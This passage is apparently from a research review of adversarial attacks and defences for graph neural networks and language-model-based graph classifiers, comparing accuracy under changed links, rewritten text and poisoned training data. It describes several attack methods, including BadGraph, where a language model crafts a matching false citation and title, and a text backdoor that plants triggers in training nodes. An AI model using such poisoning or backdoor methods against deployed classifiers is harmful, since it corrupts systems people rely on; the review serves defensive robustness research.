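The tests covered ordinary GNNs, GNNs with defences, and three GraphLLMs. The GNNs received text as vectors from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The GraphLLMs used Mistral-7B, a larger model with seven billion parameters. The simplest GraphLLM, SFT-neighbor, is Mistral-7B trained further on prompts that contain a paper's text and the texts of up to six neighbours. LLaGA converts information about the graph into vectors that the language model can take as input. GraphGPT also aligns graph and text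 representations, and then trains the model to follow instructions.

In the evasion tests, 60% of the nodes had labels for training and the test nodes joined the graph later. The link attack changed 20% of the edges. Lei and colleagues designed these changes against a GCN with word-indicator features and then applied them to every other model. For the text attack, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite 40% of the test nodes' texts. They told it to make each text as different as possible from the original and to avoid the topics of the node and its neighbours.

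The table shows percent accuracy on Cora and PubMed, averaged over three random splits. RUNG is a recent GNN that limits the influence of neighbours with unusual representations.

| Model | Cora: clean | Cora: links changed | Cora: text changed | PubMed: clean | PubMed: links changed | PubMed: text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8 | 73.3 | 81.1 | 88.8 | 82.9 | 80.1 |
| GNNGuard | 83.6 | 83.6 | 51.9 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 65.7 |
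| RUNG | 84.9 | 84.6 | 62.1 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 66.5 |
| LLaGA | 86.3 | 75.2 | 81.7 | 90.2 | 87.4 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPT | 81.1 | 77.7 | 66.5 | 94.1 | 93.6 | 71.2 |
| SFT-neighbor | 88.3 | 82.4 | 75.7 | 95.1 | 94.7 | 72.3 |

The models that best withstood changed links did badly when the text changed. On Cora, GNNGuard lost nothing to the link attack and 32 points to the text attack, while the undefended GCN lost 14 and 7. (GraphGPT's results under the text attack varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of about 15 points on both datasets.)

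This trade-off follows from how the models combine a node with its neighbours. Suppose a paper has four genuine neighbours on its own topic, and an attacker replaces its text with an abstract on something else. A GCN still gives most of the weight to the four neighbours and will probably classify the paper correctly. A similarity filter deletes all four links because the new text resembles none of the neighbours, which leaves only the false text. If the attacker instead keeps the text and adds four false links, the filter removes them, but they mislead the GCN.

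The size of GNNGuard's drop in accuracy fits this explanation. A model that relied on text alone and misclassified every rewritten paper would keep about 60% of its clean accuracy. For GNNGuard on Cora, that would be an accuracy of 50.2%, close to the 51.9% that Lei and colleagues measured. By the same calculation, SFT-neighbor would have scored 53.0%, but it scored 75.7%, so it must have used the neighbours' texts to classify many of the rewritten papers.

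Adding a similarity filter to SFT-neighbor gives a cleaner comparison, because the underlying model stays the same. On Cora, the filter raised accuracy under the link attack from 82.4% to 84.2% but lowered it under the text attack from 75.7% to 53.4%. Training on artificially damaged links generally helped against changed links, and training on artificially damaged text generally helped against changed text, but no version did better against both.

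### Detecting which part is false

Lei and colleagues propose SFT-auto, a model designed to detect what an attacker changed. They give some training papers text from another class and train the model to label these papers "text attacked". They also train it to classify papers from their neighbours' texts alone. At test time, the model ignores the text of any node it flags. If it doesn't flag a node but the node's text differs from that of at least half of its neighbours, the model keeps the text and drops the dissimilar neighbours.

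SFT-auto's gain over SFT-neighbor was largest on WikiCS, where it kept 77.8% accuracy under the text attack, compared with 51.5% for SFT-neighbor. On PubMed it kept 77.9%, compared with 72.3%. On Cora the gain was only about one point, and clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 83.3%. The undefended GCN did better than SFT-auto under the text attack on Cora and PubMed.

The detector also depends on homophily, because its prompt instructs the model to treat a paper as suspicious if its class differs from most of its neighbours' classes. In a heterophilous graph, many nodes that have not been attacked meet that condition. The detector's results under the link attack are also uncertain, because the figures for SFT-auto on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and WikiCS appear in a separate table as those of SFT-neighbor. One of the two tables is probably mislabelled.

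### Why GNNGuard improved

Earlier studies usually tested GNNGuard on word counts, where it did not rank highly. Lei and colleagues tested it on several kinds of text features, including vectors from MiniLM, a compact language model for comparing sentences. Accuracy on Cora before and after the link attack was as follows.

| Text features | GNNGuard, clean | GNNGuard, attacked | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked |
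|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word indicators | 82.3 | 67.2 | 86.0 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.5 | 73.4 | 86.8 | 73.1 |
| MiniLM | 82.8 | 82.8 | 86.4 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa | 83.6 | 83.6 | 87.8 | 73.3 |

GNNGuard needs a threshold that keeps links within a class and removes links between classes. With word indicators, two papers on the same topic can look unrelated because they use different terms, while papers on different topics share general vocabulary. MiniLM and RoBERTa place texts with similar meanings close together, so a threshold separates the two kinds of link better. A larger language model is not necessarily better. With vectors from Mistral-7B, GNNGuard was hardly more accurate under attack than the GCN.

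The separation is far from complete, however. On the Photo graph, a RoBERTa threshold that removes 80% of the links between classes keeps only 40% of the links within classes. On Cora, GNNGuard's mean accuracy and standard deviation were the same to two decimal places before and after the attack, with both MiniLM and RoBERTa. This suggests that the model was using few links even before the attack. Its clean accuracy, about four points below the GCN's, and its large loss under the text attack also suggest this. At least part of its robustness on Cora therefore probably comes from behaving like an MLP, which ignores links.

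The choice of one threshold for both training and testing adds to this problem. Guardual, a variant that Lei and colleagues introduce, uses two. Let $P_{\text{keep}}(\tau)$ be the share of links within classes that a threshold $\tau$ keeps, and $P_{\text{cut}}(\tau)$ the share of links between classes that it removes. The training threshold maximizes

$$0.7\,P_{\text{keep}}(\tau) + 0.3\,P_{\text{cut}}(\tau),$$

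and the test threshold gives the two shares equal weight. With RoBERTa, the thresholds on Cora are 0.25 for training and 0.50 for testing. Guardual gained little on Cora, but on Photo it raised accuracy under the link attack from 63.0% to 73.8%, at a cost of three points of clean accuracy. Calculating the two shares requires the labels at both ends of a link, so a defender with few labels would have to estimate them.

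The link attack in these tests used word indicators, which gives a defender with RoBERTa an advantage. When the attacker also used RoBERTa, the GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 73.3% to 69.4%. When both attacker and defender used MiniLM, it was 63.0%, compared with 66.1% when both used word indicators. The better features therefore did not make the GCN more robust to an attacker who also had them.

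Lei and colleagues also tried an attack on GNNGuard that adds or removes links only between nodes whose similarity is above a set limit. The attack did the most damage when this limit was close to GNNGuard's own threshold. With a much lower limit, GNNGuard filtered out many of the changes, and with a much higher one, the attacker had few harmful links to choose from. On PubMed, however, a limit of 0.5 strengthened the attack on all the models. RoBERTa similarities on PubMed cluster around 0.6 both within and between classes, so this limit left many harmful links available.

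### Why PubMed understates the danger

PubMed abstracts predict the class so well that the citations hardly help a language model. Lei and colleagues measured this by training Mistral-7B with and without the neighbours' texts. The text-only version serves the same purpose as the MLP baseline in earlier sections. The last two columns of the table give the percentage points lost when the attack changed 20% of the edges.

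| Dataset | Edges per node | Text only | Text and neighbours | SFT-neighbor's loss | GCN's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.0 | 83.0 | 88.3 | 5.9 | 14.5 |
| PubMed | 2.2 | 95.0 | 95.1 | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Photo | 10.4 | 80.8 | 87.5 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Computer | 8.3 | 77.2 | 89.7 | 7.4 | 34.2 |

Neighbours add 0.1 points on PubMed and 12.5 on Computer, so an attacker who makes the links useless can do far more harm on Computer. Researchers who tested SFT-neighbor only on PubMed would conclude that changing the links barely affects it.

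Some of the difference must come from the budget, since 20% of the edges allows about four times as many changes per node on Photo and Computer as on PubMed. The experiment does not separate the effect of the budget from that of the text's usefulness. Cora is a better comparison because its density is close to PubMed's. On Cora, neighbours add 5.3 points, and both models lose more than twice as much as on PubMed.

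On Photo, the attacked GCN scored 57.4%, well below the text-only model's 80.8%. On PubMed, the text-only model beat the GCN by more than six points even before the attack. A user with access to the abstracts would therefore have little reason to choose any of the GNNs in a PubMed robustness ranking.

### When the training data is false

In their poisoning tests, Lei and colleagues gave the models labels for 10% of the nodes and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 80% of the texts in this training set to be about a different topic. The labels stayed the same, so most training examples had a text that didn't match its label.

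SFT-neighbor's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 46.4% on CiteSeer. Of the 17 GNNs tested with RoBERTa features, nine lost between five and ten points and seven lost less. The other, GNNGuard, fell to 18.0%. Its accuracy was exactly the same with all three kinds of text features, which would happen if it put every paper in the same class.

GNNs have an advantage here because only 8% of the papers in the graph have poisoned text. Most neighbours of a training paper still have their original text, and the GNN learns to connect the label with the average of these texts. SFT-neighbor also uses neighbours, but it learns largely from the training paper's own text, which is usually poisoned.

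The damage varied greatly between datasets. SFT-neighbor lost 7.0 points on Cora and 0.7 on PubMed. Part of the gap between Cora and CiteSeer is probably because CiteSeer has fewer links per paper, and its neighbours' texts did not improve SFT-neighbor's clean accuracy in this setting. PubMed's neighbours did not help either, but its training set still contained about 400 genuine examples, compared with about 60 for CiteSeer. The other GraphLLMs did not follow the same pattern. LLaGA lost nothing on Cora but 18 points on CiteSeer and 13 on PubMed.

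Poisoned links also harmed SFT-neighbor, which fell from 79.4% to 69.7% on Cora. Two GNNs that combine information from several steps away, APPNP and EvenNet, stayed above 80%. (The main text gives the budget for this attack as 30% of the edges, but the tables for GNNs say 20%.)

### Attacks that combine links and text

Attacks that combine false links with false text can be much stronger than either alone, but their strength depends on how the model encodes text. Lei and colleagues tested WTGIA, which inserts new nodes with their own text and links. On Cora it added 60 papers with about 17 links each. The GCN's accuracy fell to 59.3% with word-indicator features, which WTGIA optimizes, but was 85.4% with RoBERTa features, about two points below its clean accuracy. The accuracy of SFT-neighbor, which takes the text directly as input, fell from 88.3% to 79.9% on Cora and stayed near 95% on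 PubMed.

Small changes of wording can lose most of their effect when the model uses different text features. TextFooler replaces individual words with others that preserve the meaning. Lei and colleagues used it with MiniLM to alter the texts in Cora, and a GCN with MiniLM features then scored 57.3%. On the same altered texts, a GCN with word indicators scored 85.3% and one with RoBERTa features scored 87.4%, both close to their accuracy on the original texts.

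BadGraph, the attack in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, avoids this dependence by having a language model look for changes that make sense to any reader. For each target, a small GNN first finds the candidates that differ most from it. The language model then deletes the link to the target's most relevant neighbour and adds one to the least related candidate. Finally, it rewrites the target's title to include a keyword from that candidate's title, so the false text and the false link point to the same class. This takes two queries per target and costs about $0.0009.

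The study uses Cora, ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-products, but not PubMed. The table gives accuracy for a GCN with features from Sentence-BERT, a language model for comparing sentences. It also gives accuracy for DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that classified nodes from a prompt without training on the dataset.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | Text changed | Links changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
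| Cora | GCN | 87.1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 56.0 |
| Cora | DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9 | 25.6 | 67.0 | 17.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | GCN | 67.0 | 66.6 | 62.7 | 59.3 |
| ogbn-arxiv | DeepSeek-V3 | 64.6 | 44.3 | 55.6 | 22.9 |
| ogbn-products | GCN | 87.3 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 77.6 |
| ogbn-products | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.1 | 60.2 | 75.2 | 55.8 |

On Cora, the GCN's accuracy fell by 7 points when the attacker changed only the text, 9 when the attacker changed only the links, and 31 when the attacker changed both. Accuracy was 63.9% instead of 56.0% when the new title and the new link pointed to different classes, so part of the effect comes from the two pointing to the same class. A defence that has passed separate tests against changed links and changed text could still fail against the combined attack.

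Better text features did not help the GCN here. With simple word weights, it kept 71.3% on Cora under the combined attack, 15 points more than with Sentence-BERT. Lei and colleagues found an advantage for modern features, but their main link attack did not change the text. Features that capture the meaning of a title also change more when an attacker alters that meaning.

Some of BadGraph's other results provide little evidence about robustness. Without training, Mistral-7B classified only 9.3% of the ogbn-arxiv targets correctly before the attack, so the attack could not lower its accuracy much. Lei and colleagues exclude models with low clean accuracy for this reason.

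*Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor attack, which makes a model behave normally until it meets a trigger. The attacker poisons training nodes equal in number to 1% of the unlabelled nodes, giving them a chosen label and replacing or extending their text with generated text. Similar text at test time should then make the model predict that label. The paper tests the attack on Cora, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, without changing any links.

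The triggers succeeded on 96% to 100% of the test nodes that carried them. Defences that remove unusual nodes or links between dissimilar nodes mostly failed to stop them. On Cora, the version of the attack that only adds text succeeded 99.96% of the time with a modern text encoder but 18.8% with word features. A robustness test on the traditional version of Cora, which uses word features, would therefore miss most of this danger.

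Generated text that fits the target class might lead a model to predict that class even without poisoned training data, especially when the text replaces the whole original, so the success rate does not measure the backdoor's effect alone. The poisoned models were also more accurate on clean nodes than the clean reference model, at 86.7% compared with 77.8% on Cora. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved them that much, which suggests that the reference model used weaker features or a different setup.

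### Language models as aids to GNNs

Language models can also help a GNN without making the final prediction. In *Are LLMs Better GNN Helpers?*, Wang, Kharel and colleagues (2025) tested such methods on Cora after randomly removing links, features, labels or nodes. Some methods use a language model to encode the papers, while others use it to write explanations or invent additional labelled papers.

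Using a language model to encode the text helped most. Averaged over the separate kinds of damage, a GCN with Mistral-7B features scored 85.1%, compared with 82.6% for an ordinary GCN. TAPE, which adds written explanations, scored 81.5%. LLM4NG, which adds invented papers, scored 83.7%, slightly less than ACM-GNN, a GNN that uses no language model (84.2%). Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results of the methods that add text to generated texts that were too similar across classes and too inconsistent within them.

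The ranking of the methods changed when several kinds of severe damage occurred together. In one such group of tests, the ordinary GCN scored 34.0%, TAPE 55.6%, LLM4NG 59.3% and the GCN with Mistral-7B features 72.6%. Generated text was more useful when little of the original graph remained. None of this damage came from an attacker looking for the model's weak points, so the results do not show how these methods would perform against BadGraph.

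Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, replace the usual exchange of information along links with a search. Their method, RTA, finds relevant nodes and gives their representations and known labels to an MLP. They report better robustness than strong GNNs on several text-attributed graphs. An attacker can still affect RTA with false links, because it adds the texts of linked neighbours when it encodes a node, and with false text, which can change which nodes the search returns.

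### Whether the models have seen the answers

Language models are trained on large collections of web text, which probably include many of the papers in these datasets but not necessarily their labels. The text is most likely to include the labels for ogbn-arxiv, because arXiv's web pages show a paper's subject area next to its title. The usual files for Cora and PubMed identify papers by number, so a model would have to connect the number to the title before it could recall a label.

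Researchers can test for such exposure by comparing a model's accuracy on old papers with its accuracy on papers published after its training data ends. Jin Huang and colleagues did this with arXiv papers in 2023 and found no substantial evidence that leaked data explained the accuracy of the language models they tested. Xiaoxin He and colleagues also built a graph of arXiv papers from 2023, on which ChatGPT did about as well as on ogbn-arxiv. These tests don't show whether leaked data affects the accuracy of newer language models, or accuracy on Cora and PubMed, which contain only papers from before 2003 and 2012 respectively.

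Accuracy without training gives a rough upper limit on how many labels a model can recall. In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, Mistral-7B classified 43.7% of the Cora targets correctly from a prompt, so it cannot have recalled more than that share of the labels in this test. When Lei and colleagues trained the same model on text alone, its accuracy on Cora was 75.5% with labels for 10% of the papers and 83.0% with labels for 60%. A model that could already recall the labels would have gained less from the additional ones. On PubMed the scores were 93.9% and 95.0%, a smaller gain that is more consistent with recall. But a diabetes abstract often names the type of diabetes, so a model could reach such scores from the abstract alone.

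Even limited recall could distort a robustness score. Suppose a model remembers the labels of a share $m$ of the test papers and recognizes them as long as their text is unchanged. On the other papers, its accuracy is $a$ before an attack on links and $a'$ after it. The measured loss is then

$$\left[m + (1-m)a\right] - \left[m + (1-m)a'\right] = (1-m)(a-a').$$

With $m = 0.2$, $a = 0.8$ and $a' = 0.6$, clean accuracy is 84% instead of 80%, and accuracy falls by 16 points instead of 20 when links are changed. Recall makes the model look both more accurate and more robust to these changes.

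An attack on text can instead exaggerate the loss in accuracy, because rewriting a title may prevent the model from recognizing the paper. If accuracy on all the papers falls from 84% to 50%, the measured loss is 34 points, although a model that didn't rely on recognizing papers would have lost only 30.

DeepSeek-V3's results on Cora fit this pattern, as its accuracy fell 5 points when the links changed and 46 when the text changed. They would fit equally well if the model inferred the topic from the title without recalling anything. Rewording the titles without changing their meaning would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that infers the topic should keep most of its accuracy, unlike one that recognizes the exact title.

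## Whether an altered graph keeps the same correct label

The robustness scores in the previous sections depend on the assumption that an alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. If the label does change, a model may be right to change its prediction and is wrong to keep it.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three definitions of a successful attack. Let $f$ be the model, $c$ the correct label, $x$ the original input and $x'$ the altered one. An attack succeeds if

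- the prediction changes, $f(x') \neq f(x)$;
- the prediction differs from the original label, $f(x') \neq c(x)$; or
- the prediction differs from the label that is correct after the alteration, $f(x') \neq c(x')$.

Adversarial accuracy uses the second definition. The third is closer to what a user of the model cares about, but researchers usually have no labels for altered inputs, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out. The three definitions agree if the model classified the original input correctly and the alteration preserves the correct label.

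### Why people can check images but not graphs

With images, researchers can ask people to label the altered versions. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) did this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using a model that reads handwritten digits. The model came with a proof that, for 87% of test images, its prediction was correct and no change within a certain limit per pixel could alter it. The researchers altered images by hand within that limit, and a panel of people saw a different digit in 88% of them. The model's predictions matched the panel's labels on only 12% of the altered images, about what guessing would achieve. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the model would keep its original prediction even when the correct label had changed.

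No human panel is available to check whether an altered graph keeps the same correct label. Zügner and colleagues give two reasons: a large graph is impossible to inspect by eye, and the smallest possible change is a whole edge. Most papers in Cora have between two and five edges, so one edge can be a large part of what the graph records about a paper. An attacker whose budget equals the target paper's degree can delete all of its edges, and a global budget usually doesn't limit the number of changes to any single paper.

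### A synthetic graph with a known best answer

To find out when the correct label changes, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, generated graphs from a contextual stochastic block model. It creates each node in three steps:

1. Draw one of two classes with equal probability.
2. Draw 21 features from a bell-shaped distribution around the average for that class.
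3. Link the node to each existing node with probability $p$ = 0.63% if they share a class and $q$ = 0.15% if they do not.

With 1,000 nodes and these probabilities, each node has on average about 3.2 neighbours from its own class and 0.7 from the other, almost the same as in Cora. The parameter $K$ is the distance between the two class averages, measured in standard deviations of the features. When $K$ is small, the features barely distinguish the classes, so a classifier has to rely on the links.

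Because the probabilities are known, so is the best possible classifier. This Bayes classifier picks the class that is most probable given the features, the links and the labels of the other nodes. If the two classes are equally large and the new node has $n_1$ neighbours in class 1 and $n_0$ in class 0, its decision depends on the sign of

$$\log\frac{P(\text{class }1)}{P(\text{class }0)} \approx s + 1.44\,(n_1 - n_0),$$

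where $s$ is the evidence from the features. The factor 1.44 is roughly $\log(p/q)$, the evidence that one link provides. For a node of class 1 with exactly average features, $s = K^2/2$.

Suppose such a node has three neighbours in its own class and one in the other. With $K = 1$, the sum is $0.5 + 2.88 = 3.38$, and adding three links to class 0 makes it negative. With $K = 5$, the sum is 15.38, and 11 added links are needed to make it negative. The number of changes needed to alter the most probable class therefore depends on the node's features as well as its degree.

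Gosch and colleagues treat the Bayes classifier's prediction as the correct label. The table gives the percentage of nodes whose correct label changes after an attacker adds links to the other class. No other kind of edge change alters the label faster.

| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 1.5 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy without links | 59.0 | 68.4 | 76.5 | 92.6 | 97.5 |
| Best accuracy with links | 90.3 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 97.4 | 99.0 |
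| Label changes: 1 added link | 11.2 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Label changes: 2 added links | 31.2 | 25.7 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Label changes: 4 added links | 73.0 | 66.6 | 58.1 | 25.7 | 9.8 |
| Label changes: as many as the degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 49.1 | 21.9 | 9.0 |
| Label changes: degree plus 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 92.9 | 51.7 | 24.8 |

The last row is close to the budget in the original Nettack study. When features are weak, that budget includes, for most nodes, at least one graph in which another class has become more probable. This does not mean that most graphs within the budget are like that, or that an attack has to make that many changes to fool a model.

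The accuracy gained from using links roughly indicates where the real datasets belong in this table. On Cora, a GCN is 15 to 20 points more accurate than an MLP, similar to the 16.6 points at $K = 1.5$. On PubMed with plentiful labels, the gap is about one point, similar to $K = 4$. This comparison is loose because the synthetic graphs have only two classes and a GCN is not the best possible classifier. Still, it suggests that changed labels are a smaller concern on PubMed than on Cora.

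### Over-robust predictions

Gosch and colleagues call the classifier that supplies the correct label the reference classifier, $g$. Their definitions apply only to nodes on which the model $f$ and the reference agree before the attack. An altered graph $G'$ is an adversarial example if the reference keeps its answer and the model changes its prediction:

$$g(G') = g(G), \qquad f(G') \neq f(G).$$

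It is an over-robust example if the reference changes its answer and the model keeps its prediction:

$$g(G') \neq g(G), \qquad f(G') = f(G).$$

Ordinary adversarial accuracy compares predictions with the original labels, so it counts an over-robust prediction as a success. Suppose a model always predicts the correct label, and an attack changes the correct labels of 30 out of 100 test papers. The model's predictions change with those labels, so its adversarial accuracy is 70%. An MLP that classified 70 of the papers correctly before the attack makes the same predictions afterwards, so its adversarial accuracy is also 70%.

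The first model's predictions still match the new labels for all 100 papers. If the MLP was right about 21 of the 30 affected papers before the change, it is now wrong about those 21 and right, by accident, about the other nine. That gives it 58 correct predictions in total, and its 21 new errors are over-robust predictions.

A constant classifier, which puts every paper in the same class, is the limiting case. It classifies 50 papers correctly but has no adversarial examples on any graph, so by this measure it is as good as the reference. Only its over-robust examples and low clean accuracy show the problem.

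Clean accuracy remains necessary even with definitions of both adversarial and over-robust examples. Gosch and colleagues prove that a classifier always giving the opposite of the reference's answer has neither kind of example, since it never agrees with the reference.

### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many edge changes a prediction withstands, divide by the node's degree, and average over the test nodes. The result is $R(f)$. They then calculate $R(f,g)$, which stops counting when the correct label changes. The over-robust share is

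$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

Suppose a node has four links and its correct label changes at the third insertion. If the model keeps its prediction through four insertions, the node adds $4/4$ to the first total and $2/4$ to the second, so half of its measured robustness is over-robustness. If a better attack changes the prediction at the second insertion, the node adds $1/4$ to both totals, and none of its measured robustness is over-robustness. The share of over-robustness therefore depends on the attack as well as the model.

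The next table shows the over-robust share, in percent, for $K = 0.5$ and a budget equal to the target's degree. "Similar nodes" is a deliberately weak attack that links the target to the nodes in the other class whose features are most similar to its own. DICE here only adds random links between classes. GR-BCD is a greedy variant of PR-BCD that uses the gradients of the model under attack, so it cannot attack an MLP, which has no gradient with respect to links.

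| Model | Similar nodes | DICE | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 35.6 | 35.0 | 26.4 | – |
| GraphSAGE | 32.3 | 29.9 | 17.7 | – |
| GCN | 30.3 | 29.2 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Label propagation alone | 13.7 | 13.4 | 5.4 | – |

Under the weak attacks, the GCN's share is close to the MLP's. The GCN's share shrinks as features become more informative, falling from 11.4% at $K = 0.5$ to 0.8% at $K = 2$ under Nettack.

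The correction barely changed the ranking of models by robustness when the attack was Nettack or GR-BCD. Under DICE, label propagation looked like the least robust method at every $K$ before the correction, but it was the most robust for $K$ up to 0.5 afterwards. This is another reason to distrust a defence tested only against random changes. The problem remains for strong defences even under strong attacks, since a model that withstood every change by Nettack would have the same share as the MLP, 26.4%. Gosch and colleagues asked which kind of robustness existing defences improve, but they did not test defences such as GNNGuard.

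Adding label propagation to a GCN lowered the share of over-robustness under every attack. The combined method keeps the known labels, uses the GCN's predictions for the other nodes, and spreads both along the edges. At $K = 0.5$ it also raised clean accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1%. Much of the benefit probably comes from the extra information in the known labels. The Bayes classifier knows the classes of a node's neighbours, whereas a GCN has to infer them from features that, at this $K$, are barely better than chance. Part of the GCN's measured over-robustness therefore comes from not knowing the new neighbours' classes.

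### What happened on real citation graphs

Nobody knows the best possible classifier for Cora or PubMed, so Gosch and colleagues could not calculate the over-robust share for those datasets. Instead, they added up to 128 links from a test paper to similar papers in one other class and counted how many it took to change the prediction. The test papers joined the graph after training.

On Cora ML, the median paper with a single link kept its predicted label through more than ten inserted links. In the toy model from the first section, three would have been enough to change the label. With only 20 training labels per class, papers with one link on Cora, Cora ML, CiteSeer and PubMed kept their predicted labels through more than 40 insertions on average when the new links went to the class that was hardest to make the model predict. On PubMed, most predictions appeared to stay the same after all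 128 insertions.

Label propagation again reduced this resistance with little or no loss of accuracy. With plentiful labels, the GCN's accuracy rose from 87.6% to 87.8% on Cora and fell from 85.3% to 84.3% on PubMed. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust.

The evidence for that conjecture is weaker than the evidence from synthetic graphs. The attack chose new neighbours that resembled the target, so their features gave a GCN little evidence that they belonged to another class. On PubMed, the text also nearly determines the label, as the text-only results in the previous section showed. A diabetes paper whose abstract clearly concerns type 1 should keep its label after the attack adds 128 false citations, so a model that still predicts type 1 may be correct.

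### Whether links are only evidence

A more general objection is that a paper's topic arguably depends on its content, regardless of what it cites. A paper on reinforcement learning is still about reinforcement learning after an attacker links it to ten papers on neural networks, and a book is still a book after false purchase records link it to toys. On this view, no change to the edges of Cora, PubMed or ogbn-products can alter a correct label.

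The synthetic model supports this objection more than its use by Gosch and colleagues might suggest. It draws a node's class first and its links afterwards, so an attacker who edits the links later cannot change the class. The edits can change only which class is most probable, and only for someone who assumes that nobody has tampered with the graph. A defender who expects tampering should give the links less weight than the Bayes classifier does, and would sometimes be right to keep a prediction that counts as over-robust under the definitions.

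Theorists who study attacks on block models without node features also treat the original classes as the correct labels. *Robust recovery for stochastic block models* (2021) defines the goal as recovering the labels that generated the graph. In *Minimax Rates for Robust Community Detection*, Liu and Moitra (2022) let an adversary arbitrarily rewire a share $\varepsilon$ of the nodes. Their algorithm's error is at most an error that would exist without an attack plus a term proportional to $\varepsilon$. In *Optimal Robust Community Detection*, Hopkins, Hua and colleagues (2026) let an adversary corrupt a small constant share of the edges. For two communities, their algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best accuracy possible without corruption, provided the corrupted share is small enough.

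These guarantees concern accuracy over the whole graph and do not protect each node. If an adversary replaces all the links of a node that has no features, its original label is still correct, but the graph no longer contains reliable evidence for it. On Cora, where nodes do have features, a model could then infer the label only from the paper's words. A test that replaces whole neighbourhoods and scores models against the original labels therefore rewards them for ignoring links, even if every label is correct.

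In some tasks, the label is defined partly by links. In Zhang and Zitnik's synthetic graphs, a node's label depends on its position in a house-shaped group, so moving an edge can change the correct label. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) applies similar reasoning to citations. In its example from CiteSeer, a paper on quantum computing has the label "Physics" until computer scientists begin to cite it, and the study then treats "Computer Science" as its new true label. The main evidence for this change, however, is that a GCN changed its prediction. A changed prediction is not enough to establish a new correct label, because by that standard no attack could cause an error.

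If a paper's content determines its label, the label stays correct when a test changes links, but it may not when a test changes text. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a robustness benchmark for graph models used without task-specific training, requires that rewritten text not belong to the original class. Lei and colleagues likewise told a language model to avoid the node's topic. If the new text is treated as the paper's actual content, a model that follows it is right but is marked wrong, while a GCN that keeps the old label because of the node's neighbours is marked correct. The original label remains correct only if the new text is treated as a false record of an unchanged paper, as when a seller puts a misleading description on a product.

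### Degree and homophily as substitutes for checking labels

Attack papers often require alterations to be "unnoticeable" by some statistical test, partly in the hope that they preserve the graph's meaning. Zügner and colleagues allowed only changes that kept the degree distribution almost the same. Their test fits a power law to the degrees before and after the attack, and is so strict that it would reject 95% of pairs of samples drawn from the same distribution.

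Even preserving every node's degree does not guarantee that the correct labels stay the same. Suppose an edge joins $i$ and $j$, both in class 0, and another joins $u$ and $v$, both in class 1. Gosch and colleagues point out that an attacker can replace these edges with one between $i$ and $v$ and one between $u$ and $j$. Every node keeps its degree, but the swap turns two links within classes into two links between classes. Repeating it can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one. In their experiments on synthetic graphs with a power-law degree distribution, Nettack produced almost the same over-robustness with the degree test as without it.

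Homophily is more relevant because it involves the labels, but a value for the whole graph is too coarse to protect a single node. Adding four links between classes on Cora lowers homophily by about 0.0006, although it could double the number of links of a typical paper. An attacker could cancel even that drop by deleting four links between classes elsewhere. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* argues that BadGraph is stealthy using a bound on the change in homophily, which has the same weakness. The bound grows with the share of all edges changed, and that share is tiny when the attack concentrates on one paper in a large graph. The attacker also needs labels to calculate homophily. *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (2022) uses a model's predictions in place of missing labels, so the model's mistakes affect the check.

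One measure for individual nodes compares a node's features with those of its neighbours, so it needs no labels. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) introduced it for attacks that insert new nodes, and added it to the attacker's objective as a penalty because a fixed limit was hard to enforce. It is less useful for attacks that rewire existing nodes. According to Gosch and colleagues, such attacks barely shift the measure, and an attacker can evade a check based on it by choosing neighbours from another class that have similar features. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) reports no significant drop in this measure after changes of 5% and 25%, which shows that the attacks would escape one kind of filter but does not show that they preserve the labels.

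These tests also detect attacks poorly. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined two tests of degree, one of clustering (how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other) and one of feature-based homophily. On Cora, they generated four times as many harmful links as they needed and kept those that disturbed a given test least. This reduced the test scores by 64% to 100%, while the attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect. The scores stayed near zero until the added links amounted to between 5% and 12% of the original number, and no test reached the usual 5% significance level when the attacker added fewer than 10%.

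Jo and colleagues instead propose a learned detector that scores how likely each link is to be false. Against one gradient attack on Cora, it rated a random false link as more suspect than a random original link 87% of the time, compared with 81% for simple feature similarity. Such a detector can help a defender, but finding a false link does not show whether the paper's correct label has changed. On that question, Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always places inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could classify a new input perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

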